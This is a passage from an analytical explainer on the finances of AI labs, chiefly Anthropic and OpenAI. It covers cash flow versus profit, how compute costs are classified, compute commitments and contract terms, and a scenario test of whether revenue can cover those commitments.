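| **Adjusted operating income** | **1.62** |
| Depreciation, interest received and differences in timing | +2.31 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **3.93** |
| Capital spending | −0.48 |
| **Free cash flow** | **3.45** |

The figures for adjusted profit, cash flow and capital spending come from Tully. The two additions were calculated by subtraction, and it is a coincidence that both are $2.31 billion.

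Timing can make cash flow look better than profit. When a business pays for a year of Claude in advance, Anthropic receives the cash at once but records the revenue month by month. It also keeps cash for longer if it pays a supplier in July for computing it used in June. Both effects can reverse, especially if growth slows and fewer new advance payments replace the old ones.

Anthropic's operating cash flow stayed positive after its operating loss returned. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months, including about $2.7 billion in the third quarter. In the first nine months of 2025, they had used $2 billion. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because of its first-half cash flow. That is a reasonable description of its cash position, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the nine months, mostly because it paid employees partly in shares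 and matched their donations.

Free cash flow also depends on who owns the chips. Anthropic's capital spending was low in the first half because suppliers owned most of the equipment it used. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips. Those purchases will reduce free cash flow when Anthropic pays for them, but the income statement will show the cost gradually, as depreciation.

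### Where a lab records its compute

To calculate operating income, a lab subtracts all its compute costs, whether for research or for customers. To calculate gross profit, it subtracts only the compute costs it counts as a cost of revenue, so it can report a higher gross margin by moving some of those costs to another expense category.

Some of this sorting requires judgement. If a lab uses the same chips to answer customers' questions during the day and run experiments at night, it has to divide their cost between the two. Compute for free users could count as a cost of revenue, because the lab is providing its product, or as marketing, because the lab hopes that some of those users will start paying.

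Larch originally recorded $40 million of compute as a cost of revenue. Suppose Larch spent $15 million of that on free users and another $10 million on chips used for both customers and research.

| $ million | All $40 million as cost of revenue | Free users moved to marketing | Shared chips also moved to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | −40 | −25 | −15 |
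| **Gross profit** | **60** | **75** | **85** |
| Research and development | −70 | −70 | −80 |
| Sales and marketing | −20 | −35 | −35 |
| General and administrative | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Operating income** | **−40** | **−40** | **−40** |

Larch's gross margin rises from 60% to 85% without any change in its business. An investor who assumes that research costs will eventually stop growing would expect much more profit from the third version of Larch than from the first. Operating income is therefore a safer basis than gross margin for comparing two labs, unless both explain how they divide their compute.

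The argument for treating the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense is weaker when a lab shows them advertisements, because those users then bring in revenue and the compute they use is a direct cost of earning it. This matters most for OpenAI, given its advertising tests and large consumer audience.

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) listed gross margin as one of five things investors still needed to know, and Futurum Group advised investors to use a "fully-loaded" gross margin, which includes every cost of providing the service.

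Press reports of Anthropic's compute costs do not quite provide it. Kahn's figures for the first half, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, add up to about $3.2 billion more than Anthropic's total compute expense of $8.945 billion.

The $9.7 billion was most likely Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries and share awards. Its operating costs for the half were about $17.0 billion. Subtracting both of Kahn's figures from that leaves $4.9 billion for sales and administration, which is plausible for a company that pays cloud partners a share of its sales. If so, at most about $6.5 billion of the research expense was for compute, and the remaining $3.2 billion or more was for people and other research costs.

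If the $2.4 billion is Anthropic's full cost of revenue, its gross margin was 85%, but that figure depends on how the company accounted for free users and shared chips. Total compute spending gives a firmer limit. Even if Anthropic had used all its compute to serve customers, it would have kept 45% of first-half revenue after paying for it.

### What "compute efficiency" measures

Anthropic's compute efficiency ratio is its revenue divided by its compute expense. Tully gives the ratio as 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. Readers can calculate it for the other periods from the accounts.

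| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Compute, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.04 | about 2.96 | 0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | about 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

Within six months, Anthropic's revenue went from less than its compute expense to twice that expense. Revenue had grown much faster than compute expense, as it must if a lab is ever to pay for its research out of revenue. The ratio of revenue to compute expense then fell because compute expense rose by 78% in the third quarter while revenue rose by 47%.

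Short-term prices could account for nearly all of that fall. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion on compute at long-term prices, and its ratio would have been 2.07. Price cuts for customers, which took $600 million off revenue, also reduced the ratio a little. Without them, it would have been 1.78 at the compute prices Anthropic actually paid.

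"Efficiency" is a slightly misleading name for this ratio. If Anthropic made its models twice as fast and passed the whole saving on to customers, its chips would do twice as much work, but the ratio might not change. If it cancelled the training of its next model, the ratio would jump immediately, even if customers later left. Gross reporting also raises the ratio, because revenue includes the cloud companies' share while the denominator includes only compute.

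The ratio also omits salaries, marketing and every other operating cost. In the third quarter, Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even on operating income, so a ratio of 1.72 meant an operating loss. The break-even ratio changes each quarter with those other costs.

The ratio may be most useful for setting a lower limit on the margin from serving customers. In the third quarter, the ratio was 1.72, which puts that limit at 42%.

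### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI therefore lost $1.60 from operations for each dollar of revenue. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays the *Financial Times*' breakdown of the company's costs.

| OpenAI in 2025 | $ billion |
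|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Research and development | about −19 |
| Sales and marketing | almost −6 |
| Serving customers, administration and other costs | about −9 |
| **Operating income** | **−20.92** |

The revenue beat OpenAI's internal target of $10 billion, but research and development alone cost $6 billion more than the company earned.

Anthropic was not obviously better off that year relative to its size. Its net loss before the accounting charge was about $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, a loss of about $1.75 per dollar of sales. The $8 billion may include items other than operating costs, so the comparison is rough.

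The two companies' operating margins had diverged by early 2026. Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares, cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $1.7 billion, or 35% of its revenue. Augment warns that the companies may use different definitions. OpenAI also reports some partner sales net, which makes its losses look larger as a percentage of revenue, but this could explain only a small part of the gap.

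Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's 2025 net loss at $60.4 billion, while other press reports put it at $38.5 billion. If both figures start from the same operating loss, the $21.9 billion difference must come from items outside the operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the roughly $40 billion between the operating loss and its net loss figure to revaluing convertible notes and preferred shares, as at Anthropic. The lower figure allows for only $17.6 billion of such items.

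One report may have left out part of the revaluation. Or one figure may cover the whole group and the other only the share of the loss belonging to OpenAI's own shareholders, since company accounts often show both. It is unclear from the available reporting which explanation is right. The $20.92 billion operating loss is the better figure for judging the business because the revaluations do not affect it.

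### Whether each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in interviews that a lab can lose money every year even though each of its models is profitable. The lab trains a model one year and sells it the next, while paying to train a much more expensive successor.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of the model trained last year | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
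| Compute for serving it | 0 | −100 | −400 |
| Training the next model | −100 | −400 | −1,600 |
| **The company's result** | **−100** | **−250** | **−1,000** |

The first model cost $100 million to train and earned $150 million after serving costs, a profit of $50 million. The second cost $400 million and earned $600 million, a profit of $200 million. The company's losses still grew tenfold, because accounting rules generally require it to expense research when it does the work. If it could spread the training cost over the following year's sales, as a factory spreads the cost of a machine, it would report a profit in years two and three.

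The weakness is the third model, which cost the company $1.6 billion to train. Suppose it brings in $1.8 billion in year four and costs $720 million to run. That leaves $1.08 billion, $520 million less than the training cost. Even if the company trains no more models, it will have lost $270 million over the four years, although two of its three models made money. When each model costs four times as much to train as the last, one disappointing model can lose more than all the earlier ones earned.

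Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published training costs and lifetime sales for each model, but their accounts allow a rough test of whether models earn back what they cost to train. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers and about $8.0 billion of operating costs other than compute leaves about $5.9 billion. Anthropic spent about $5.0 billion on all its compute in the second half of 2025, when it trained many of the models it was selling. On these figures, it recovered the cost of the models within six months. That conclusion would reverse if serving customers cost more than roughly $3.2 billion.

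Anthropic's second quarter is better evidence. The company made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for that quarter's training and research as well as for serving customers, so the profit does not depend on excluding the cost of the next model.

But the cost of training the next model does not by itself explain OpenAI's 2025 loss. The company spent about $15 billion on everything other than research and development, against revenue of $13.07 billion, so it would have lost nearly $2 billion even if it had done no research. Some of that spending went on attracting customers who may pay in later years, so its models could still be profitable over their lives.

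Treating the next model as optional is also a problem. A factory owner can delay replacing a machine for a year and keep selling the same goods, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old, so much of its training cost is closer to regular maintenance than to expansion. Failed experiments and research that contributes to several models also cost money, so a calculation that includes only successful training runs will make each model look more profitable than it was.

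Amodei's argument fits Anthropic's recent results and explains why a loss might be temporary, but the annual loss still matters. A lab's loss will end only if its sales keep growing faster than its training costs or it can slow its spending without losing customers.

### A profit that lasted one quarter

Anthropic had only one profitable quarter before it went public, and it was losing money again by the following quarter. The profitable quarter, the second, was better than the company had forecast. Anthropic had told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, and its operating profit was $415 million higher.

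Anthropic's return to a loss followed warnings in earlier reporting. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the public filing, noted that Anthropic had warned investors later quarters might not stay profitable as compute commitments came due. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, wrote the day after the filing that the company might slip into a marginal loss because of payments to its foundation. Supporters can point out that the loss was smaller than the non-cash donation charge and that operations still generated cash.

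That rebuts the claim that the business suddenly deteriorated, but it doesn't show that Anthropic can stay profitable, because compute costs grew much faster than sales in the same quarter and the adjusted margin fell too. Azhar thinks Anthropic looks able to become reliably profitable, but that its prospectus leaves open whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. One profitable quarter and one small loss are too little evidence to tell a temporary squeeze on margins from a lasting rise in costs.

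The first public filing omitted the third quarter, so for a week the latest quarter with full accounts was the best in the company's history. Readers could work out the third quarter's revenue, but not its operating loss. Outside reports were an imperfect substitute. Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg figure of 11% for the third-quarter adjusted margin, but Anthropic later reported 15%, a difference of roughly $600 million.

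Mowshowitz's reply that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts explains the delay convincingly. Anthropic also probably could not have gone public without them. SEC rules generally do not accept interim accounts more than about 135 days old, and the June figures would have passed that limit around 12 November, a week before the shares began trading. The company published the third-quarter loss on 2 November, so investors had 17 days to study it before trading began.

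## How to count compute commitments

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 10 November it had signed purchase agreements and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier press totals, published within five weeks of each other, ranged from $518 billion to $895.4 billion. Anthropic signed new deals during that time, but the totals also differed in large part because reporters counted different kinds of commitment.

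### What a lab has promised

A headline about a $50 billion deal can describe a bill the lab cannot avoid or a plan it can drop at no cost.

| Type of promise | What the lab must pay | When it reaches the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | Never, unless a contract follows |
| Option | Nothing until the lab uses it, apart from any fee | Any fee at once, the rest under the contract that follows |
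| Cancellable contract | Bills up to the end of the notice period | As the supplier provides the compute |
| Take-or-pay contract | An agreed minimum, even for compute it doesn't use | As the supplier provides the compute, or when the lab owes for a shortfall |
| Lease that has not started | Rent for the full term, once the supplier hands over the equipment | On the day the lease starts |
| Chips bought outright | The purchase price | On delivery, though any deposit appears earlier |

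In September 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as the systems were installed. The industry uses gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, to describe the size of data centres. The letter did not oblige either company to carry out the plan.

The words "up to" are another warning sign. In May 2026 Anthropic announced "up to five gigawatts" of new capacity from Amazon. The phrase gave the maximum but not the amount Anthropic had to buy. That minimum, $110 billion, became public months later.

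Under a take-or-pay contract, the minimum purchase matters most. If Larch, the invented lab from earlier, promises to buy $100 million of computing a year and needs only $60 million, it still pays the other $40 million.

Some contracts also depend on conditions, which the customer or the supplier may have to meet. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reports that Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, said Anthropic's use of new capacity depended on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building.

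### Why most of the total stays in the notes

Compute commitments and leases that have not started appear only in the notes to the financial statements because accountants generally don't record a debt for a contract that neither side has begun to carry out. Similarly, a company does not record a debt for the salaries it expects to pay over the next ten years.

A loss on a bad contract can also appear late in a company's accounts. Under US rules, a company generally records the cost of unused cloud capacity as the bills fall due. International rules require it to record the expected loss once the contract will clearly cost more than it brings in.

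A lab can get the use of the same chips in three ways, each with a different effect on its accounts. Suppose Larch needs chips that cost $40 million and last five years. It can buy them, lease them for $10 million a year, or pay a cloud company $10 million a year for the same computing. At 8% interest, five yearly payments of $10 million are worth about $40 million today.

| $ million | Cloud service | Lease | Purchase |
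|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded on signing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips on the balance sheet on the first day | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Debt on the balance sheet on the first day | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Operating cost each year | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Interest in the first year | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Total cash paid over five years | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The example leaves out electricity and staff, and assumes that Larch pays cash for any chips it buys. It also treats the lease as a finance lease, which is usual when a lease covers most of the equipment's useful life. Larch pays $50 million under either the lease or the cloud contract, but its operating income is $2 million a year higher with the lease, because operating income is calculated before interest is deducted.

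Whether a contract is for a service or contains a lease depends on who controls the machines. If the cloud company can run Larch's work on whichever chips are free, Larch is buying a service. If the contract reserves particular machines and lets Larch decide how to use them, it probably contains a lease, even if "cloud services" is in the title.

### Anthropic's main contracts

The cloud minimums in the table below come from the 2 November version of the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX terms and the estimate for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The Broadcom figure is older and comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, in a story the Utah news site KSL carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The amount for Nscale, a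 British cloud company, comes from Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Exit terms and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon, cloud | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon does the same |
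| Microsoft, cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Broadcom, chip leases | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Either side can leave only after a default |
| SpaceX, cloud | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
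| Nscale, cloud | $45 billion | Six years | Nscale must use its "best efforts" to raise finance |
| Lambda, cloud | At least $34.9 billion | Six years | $34.9 billion ends if Lambda fails to secure its building |
| Google and others, extra TPUs | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, price and how Anthropic deploys the chips |

Anthropic has smaller deals too, including a 20-year contract worth $9.1 billion with Riot Platforms. The chipmaker AMD expects to supply more than $20 billion of capacity, but that deal depends on pricing, financing and other terms.

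A contract's headline value can be much larger than the amount firmly committed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. Parekh reports that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Three months of payments come to $3.75 billion, about 8% of the headline value.

Later agreements raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. The monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. If Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, it will leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even if it paid $3.1 billion every month from October 2026 to May 2027, the total would be about $25 billion, a fifth of the maximum. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose this compute before 2029.

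The Google and Amazon contracts are much firmer. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, even because demand for Claude has fallen, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments.

### Why the reported totals differ

| Total | Reported in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners named in the confidential draft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of compute contracts plus the TPU estimate |
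| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | $475 billion of cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $630 billion | 27 October | Seven cloud and lease contracts |
| $800 billion | 29 October | Contracts for TPUs and other AI chips |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase and lease commitments |

The $518 billion is roughly the sum of the amounts listed in the draft: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI business and more than $20 billion for AMD. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom amounts make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

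By late October several of these contracts had grown, and Tully counted $630 billion across seven of them. Google's minimum at that time, $114.5 billion, plus the amounts in the contract table for Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda comes to $631 billion, so these are probably the seven.

Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases come to about $431 billion, so the 70% almost certainly refers to them. Applying the 70% to the $895.4 billion would be a mistake, because that total covers many more contracts.

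The higher October figures are harder to reproduce. Kahn gives $475 billion of cloud purchases and a total of up to $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases. That rent and the top of the TPU estimate would bring Kahn's $475 billion to $750 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the contracts at $800 billion. The seven contracts, the AMD deal and the top of the TPU estimate add up to about that much, but the filing has so many numbers that the match could be a coincidence.

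Anthropic had left its own total blank in the October filing. Rijo reports that it filled in $895.4 billion a week later, when it also raised Google's minimum by $6.8 billion. Most of the jump from $630 billion therefore came from counting more contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists three large amounts from the October filing: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and about $245 billion of obligations added after June. These add up to $832 billion, but the sum is only a rough guide because the categories overlap.

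Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that one side can terminate or that still depend on conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, has no such terms. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, and Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of that was terminable or conditional.

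That small amount also suggests that the total leaves out most of the SpaceX contracts. At the full rate, SpaceX would bill about $12 billion from June to September 2027, after Anthropic could have left. If the total included those months as terminable spending, the terminable amount would have to be much larger than $4.3 billion. Anthropic may have counted those months as firm, but it more likely counted only the months it cannot avoid. Subtracting SpaceX's $120.5 billion from $895.4 billion would then give a "firm" total that is too low, because most of that money was never included.

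Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under compute arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, mostly for the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. The $895.4 billion excludes this estimate because the amount depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Including it would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion, but would mix signed minimums with a forecast.

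### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's newer contracts are part of a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures a dedicated data centre early and chooses the chips later, instead of buying a finished cloud service. Partners find the land and power and run the site. Anthropic then leases the chips or, in some cases, buys them. Its first such data centre opened in 2026.

Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so waiting to choose the chips leaves most of the money uncommitted for longer. Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can compare prices when the building is ready. The strategy would also make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could keep scarce chips for their own AI products.

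The main disadvantage is that buildings and power contracts last much longer than chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements run for 20 years, with prices that rise annually and no limit on the fuel costs it may have to cover. The Broadcom chip leases run for five years. If Anthropic let chip leases end and didn't replace them, it could still owe 15 years of payments for the site. Delaying the choice of chips therefore helps most if demand is uncertain for a year or two, and much less if demand falls permanently.

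Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre company's power contract. It would have to pay only if that company failed to, so the guarantee is a risk but not a planned expense.

As sites open, Anthropic's balance sheet will show more assets and lease debt. If many of the leases are finance leases, its reported operating income will also be slightly higher than under cloud contracts at the same price, so comparisons of its profit margins in 2026 and 2028 will need to allow for this.

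### OpenAI's commitments

| Date | Figure | Period | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years | Commitments, including plans that were not yet contracts |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Spending target given to investors |
| Earlier in 2026 | $665 billion | Through 2030 | Spending forecast |
| September 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | Spending forecast |

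Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the $1.4 trillion figure. By then, OpenAI had announced contracts worth about $610 billion: $250 billion with Microsoft, $300 billion with Oracle, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. Much of the rest depended on plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom that set targets in gigawatts.

OpenAI replaced or enlarged some of these deals in February 2026. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round, instead of the up to $100 billion in the letter of intent. Amazon's contract grew by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also began quoting investors a lower total, $600 billion rather than $1.4 trillion, but for a shorter period. The $1.4 trillion averaged $175 billion a year over eight years. If the $600 billion covered 2026 to 2030, it averaged $120 billion a year, so the yearly average fell by only 31% while the total fell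 by 57%.

The September forecast of $750 billion has since brought the average back up to about $150 billion. Parekh describes it as an increase from $665 billion. But Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, used the same $665 billion for purchase commitments that OpenAI had already made. Unlike a purchase commitment, a forecast can include compute that OpenAI has not yet ordered. The two numbers may match by chance, but more likely one of them is mislabeled. If the $665 billion was a forecast, OpenAI's signed commitments could be considerably smaller.

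OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the total it could cancel. For the same reason, they cannot tell how much of the $1.4 trillion it has dropped and how much it has postponed until after 2030.

These plans barely appear on OpenAI's balance sheet. Dina, citing *The Information*'s review of the company's accounts, reports that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities at the end of March 2026. Its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, less than that of the software company Salesforce.

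The accounting rules would produce this result for a company that rents nearly everything. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon buy the chips, construct the buildings and borrow money if needed, so the equipment and debt appear on their balance sheets. Joint ventures such as Stargate can also keep debt off a company's balance sheet, because a company usually leaves out the debts of a venture it partly owns but doesn't control. If most of the data centres OpenAI has agreed to lease were not ready in March, those leases were not on its balance sheet either.

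These arrangements are not improper, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 looked similar. But "no debt" in OpenAI's case means that it had not borrowed money, and readers can infer little from it about how much OpenAI had promised to pay. OpenAI's lease liabilities were about 0.1% of the $665 billion.

### Common counting errors

A single data centre can appear in several companies' announcements. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's $50 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. The debt pays for the construction, and Anthropic's future payments help repay it, so adding the two would count much of the project twice. A chip order can overlap with a cloud contract in the same way if the cloud company installs those chips for the lab.

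Loans from suppliers can also lead to double counting. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on its chips, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The rent is already a commitment, so only the interest is an extra cost. That interest is not trivial, since $1 billion borrowed for five years at that rate grows to $1.54 billion.

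Reporters also add minimums to maximums. Kahn writes that Anthropic pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That figure adds $269.4 billion of cloud minimums to the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might pay SpaceX. At most about $25 billion of the SpaceX payments was unavoidable, so the minimum total was below $295 billion.

Converting gigawatts into dollars is also unreliable. Parekh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs more than $50 billion to build. At that rate, Anthropic's 11 gigawatts from Amazon and Google would cost at least $550 billion to build, but he values those deals at more than $300 billion over about ten years. The construction cost can exceed the contract value, which counts only what Anthropic pays, because the supplier may keep using the equipment or rent it to someone else.

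Sources can also misdate commitments. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date show $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, so most of the $417 billion must have come later.

Anthropic's $900.9 billion and OpenAI's $750 billion cover different periods, so the larger total does not mean that Anthropic has promised more. Anthropic's total runs to 2045, and only $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030, the period that OpenAI's forecast covers. Comparing $451.6 billion with $750 billion is still inexact, because Anthropic's figure counts signed agreements and OpenAI's is a forecast of spending.

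Averages over the whole period can also mislead, because the payments are uneven. Of its $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year from then until the end of 2045. Spread evenly over the whole period, the total would be about $47 billion a year.

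## How to test whether revenue can cover the commitments

If the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had promised by early November fell due evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $90 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, its best so far, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need about $186 billion of revenue a year, but its third-quarter revenue works out to only $68 billion a year.

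This estimate is too crude. It makes the commitments look almost impossible to meet, but the payments are uneven, Anthropic can pay its bills with a ratio well below 2.08, and it has a lot of cash. A better test is to track its cash from year to year.

### Building the test

The calculation for each year is:

**Cash at the end = cash at the start + new capital + (revenue × share left for compute) − payments due**

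The payments, taken from the schedule in Anthropic's 10 November filing, are $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. The real payments may start lower and rise, which would leave Anthropic with more cash in 2028 but the same amount at the end of 2030.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $4.6 billion of cash, or 27% of revenue, on operating costs other than compute, which left 73% for compute. The test uses a slightly more cautious 70%. On that basis, Anthropic would have had $2.0 billion left after paying for its third-quarter compute, less than the $2.7 billion of cash its operations generated.

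At 70%, Anthropic needs $101 billion of revenue to cover the payments due by September 2027, and about $167 billion a year after that. If it earns less, it has to use its savings.

Sean lists those savings as $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of September. The $146.6 billion of "liquidity" that Nolan reports also includes an unused credit line of $14.8 billion. The test leaves out the credit line because Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed.

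EconoTimes reported that the terms of the stock market listing were 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, plus a separate $26 billion placement. If all of those shares were new, the listing and placement together would raise between $84 billion and $90 billion before fees. The test assumes $85 billion in new capital, which brings Anthropic's starting funds to about $217 billion.

### When cash runs short

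The fast and slow scenarios below start from the revenue that Cape Fear Advisors calculated for the four quarters after September 2026, $193.6 billion in the fast scenario and $81.7 billion in the slow one. Both then assume growth of 20% a year, the low end of the 20% to 30% that You and Bye give as the recent growth rate of mature technology giants.

In the no-growth scenario, revenue stays at $81.7 billion a year. The last scenario follows the slow path until October 2027, when a price war cuts revenue to 40% below that path. Salaries and other costs stay as they were.

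| Cash left at the end of September, $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 282 | 327 | 405 | 522 |
| Slow growth | 203 | 155 | 120 | 102 |
| No growth | 203 | 143 | 83 | 23 |
| Slow growth, then a price war | 203 | 116 | 34 | −41 |

Surprisingly for a company with $900 billion of commitments, Anthropic runs out of cash only in the price war scenario, in about March 2030. With no growth at all, it would still have around $8 billion at the end of 2030, just as its payments fell to about $30 billion a year.

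The result depends heavily on the money from the listing. Without that extra $85 billion, cash would run out in September 2029 with no growth and in February 2029 after a price war. With slow growth, $17 billion would be left in September 2030.

A 40% fall in usage would do about as much damage as the price war, because under fixed contracts Anthropic would still pay for the idle chips. If it paid only for the compute it used, its costs would fall too.

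The table also leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for extra compute under contracts without fixed amounts. If Anthropic paid the middle of that range evenly from 2028 to 2031, it would run out of cash in the summer of 2030 with slow growth and in November 2029 with no growth. This omission is probably the biggest weakness in the reassuring version of the test, although Anthropic might not take all of that capacity if sales were poor.

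Anthropic may also buy more compute than it has committed to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. At that pace, the company would spend about $100 billion in the year to September 2027, $30 billion more than the payments due. Fast revenue growth would easily cover this, but with slow growth the company would use up $44 billion of its cash that year instead of $14 billion. The fast-growth row is too optimistic because a lab growing that quickly would sign new contracts instead of saving half a trillion dollars.

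### The same test for OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a payment schedule, so the test has to use its forecast of $750 billion of spending through 2030, an average of about $150 billion a year from 2026. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI plans to spend roughly $50 billion on compute that year, so it needs outside money even before paying salaries.

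If OpenAI also had 70% of its revenue left for compute, it would need almost $1.1 trillion of sales over the five years to cover the forecast. Revenue would have to double every year and reach $560 billion in 2030. OpenAI has recently grown faster than that. Its run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye, but they note that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year.

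In 2025, the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). The test here gives a gap of about $400 billion if revenue rises steadily to $200 billion, before counting any cash OpenAI already has. The two estimates are based on different spending plans, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. OpenAI can also cut forecast spending more easily than Anthropic can leave a signed contract.

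### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The scenarios vary so much because Anthropic has locked in most of its costs for years but not its sales. A company takes a similar risk when it rents an office building for ten years and lets out desks by the month.

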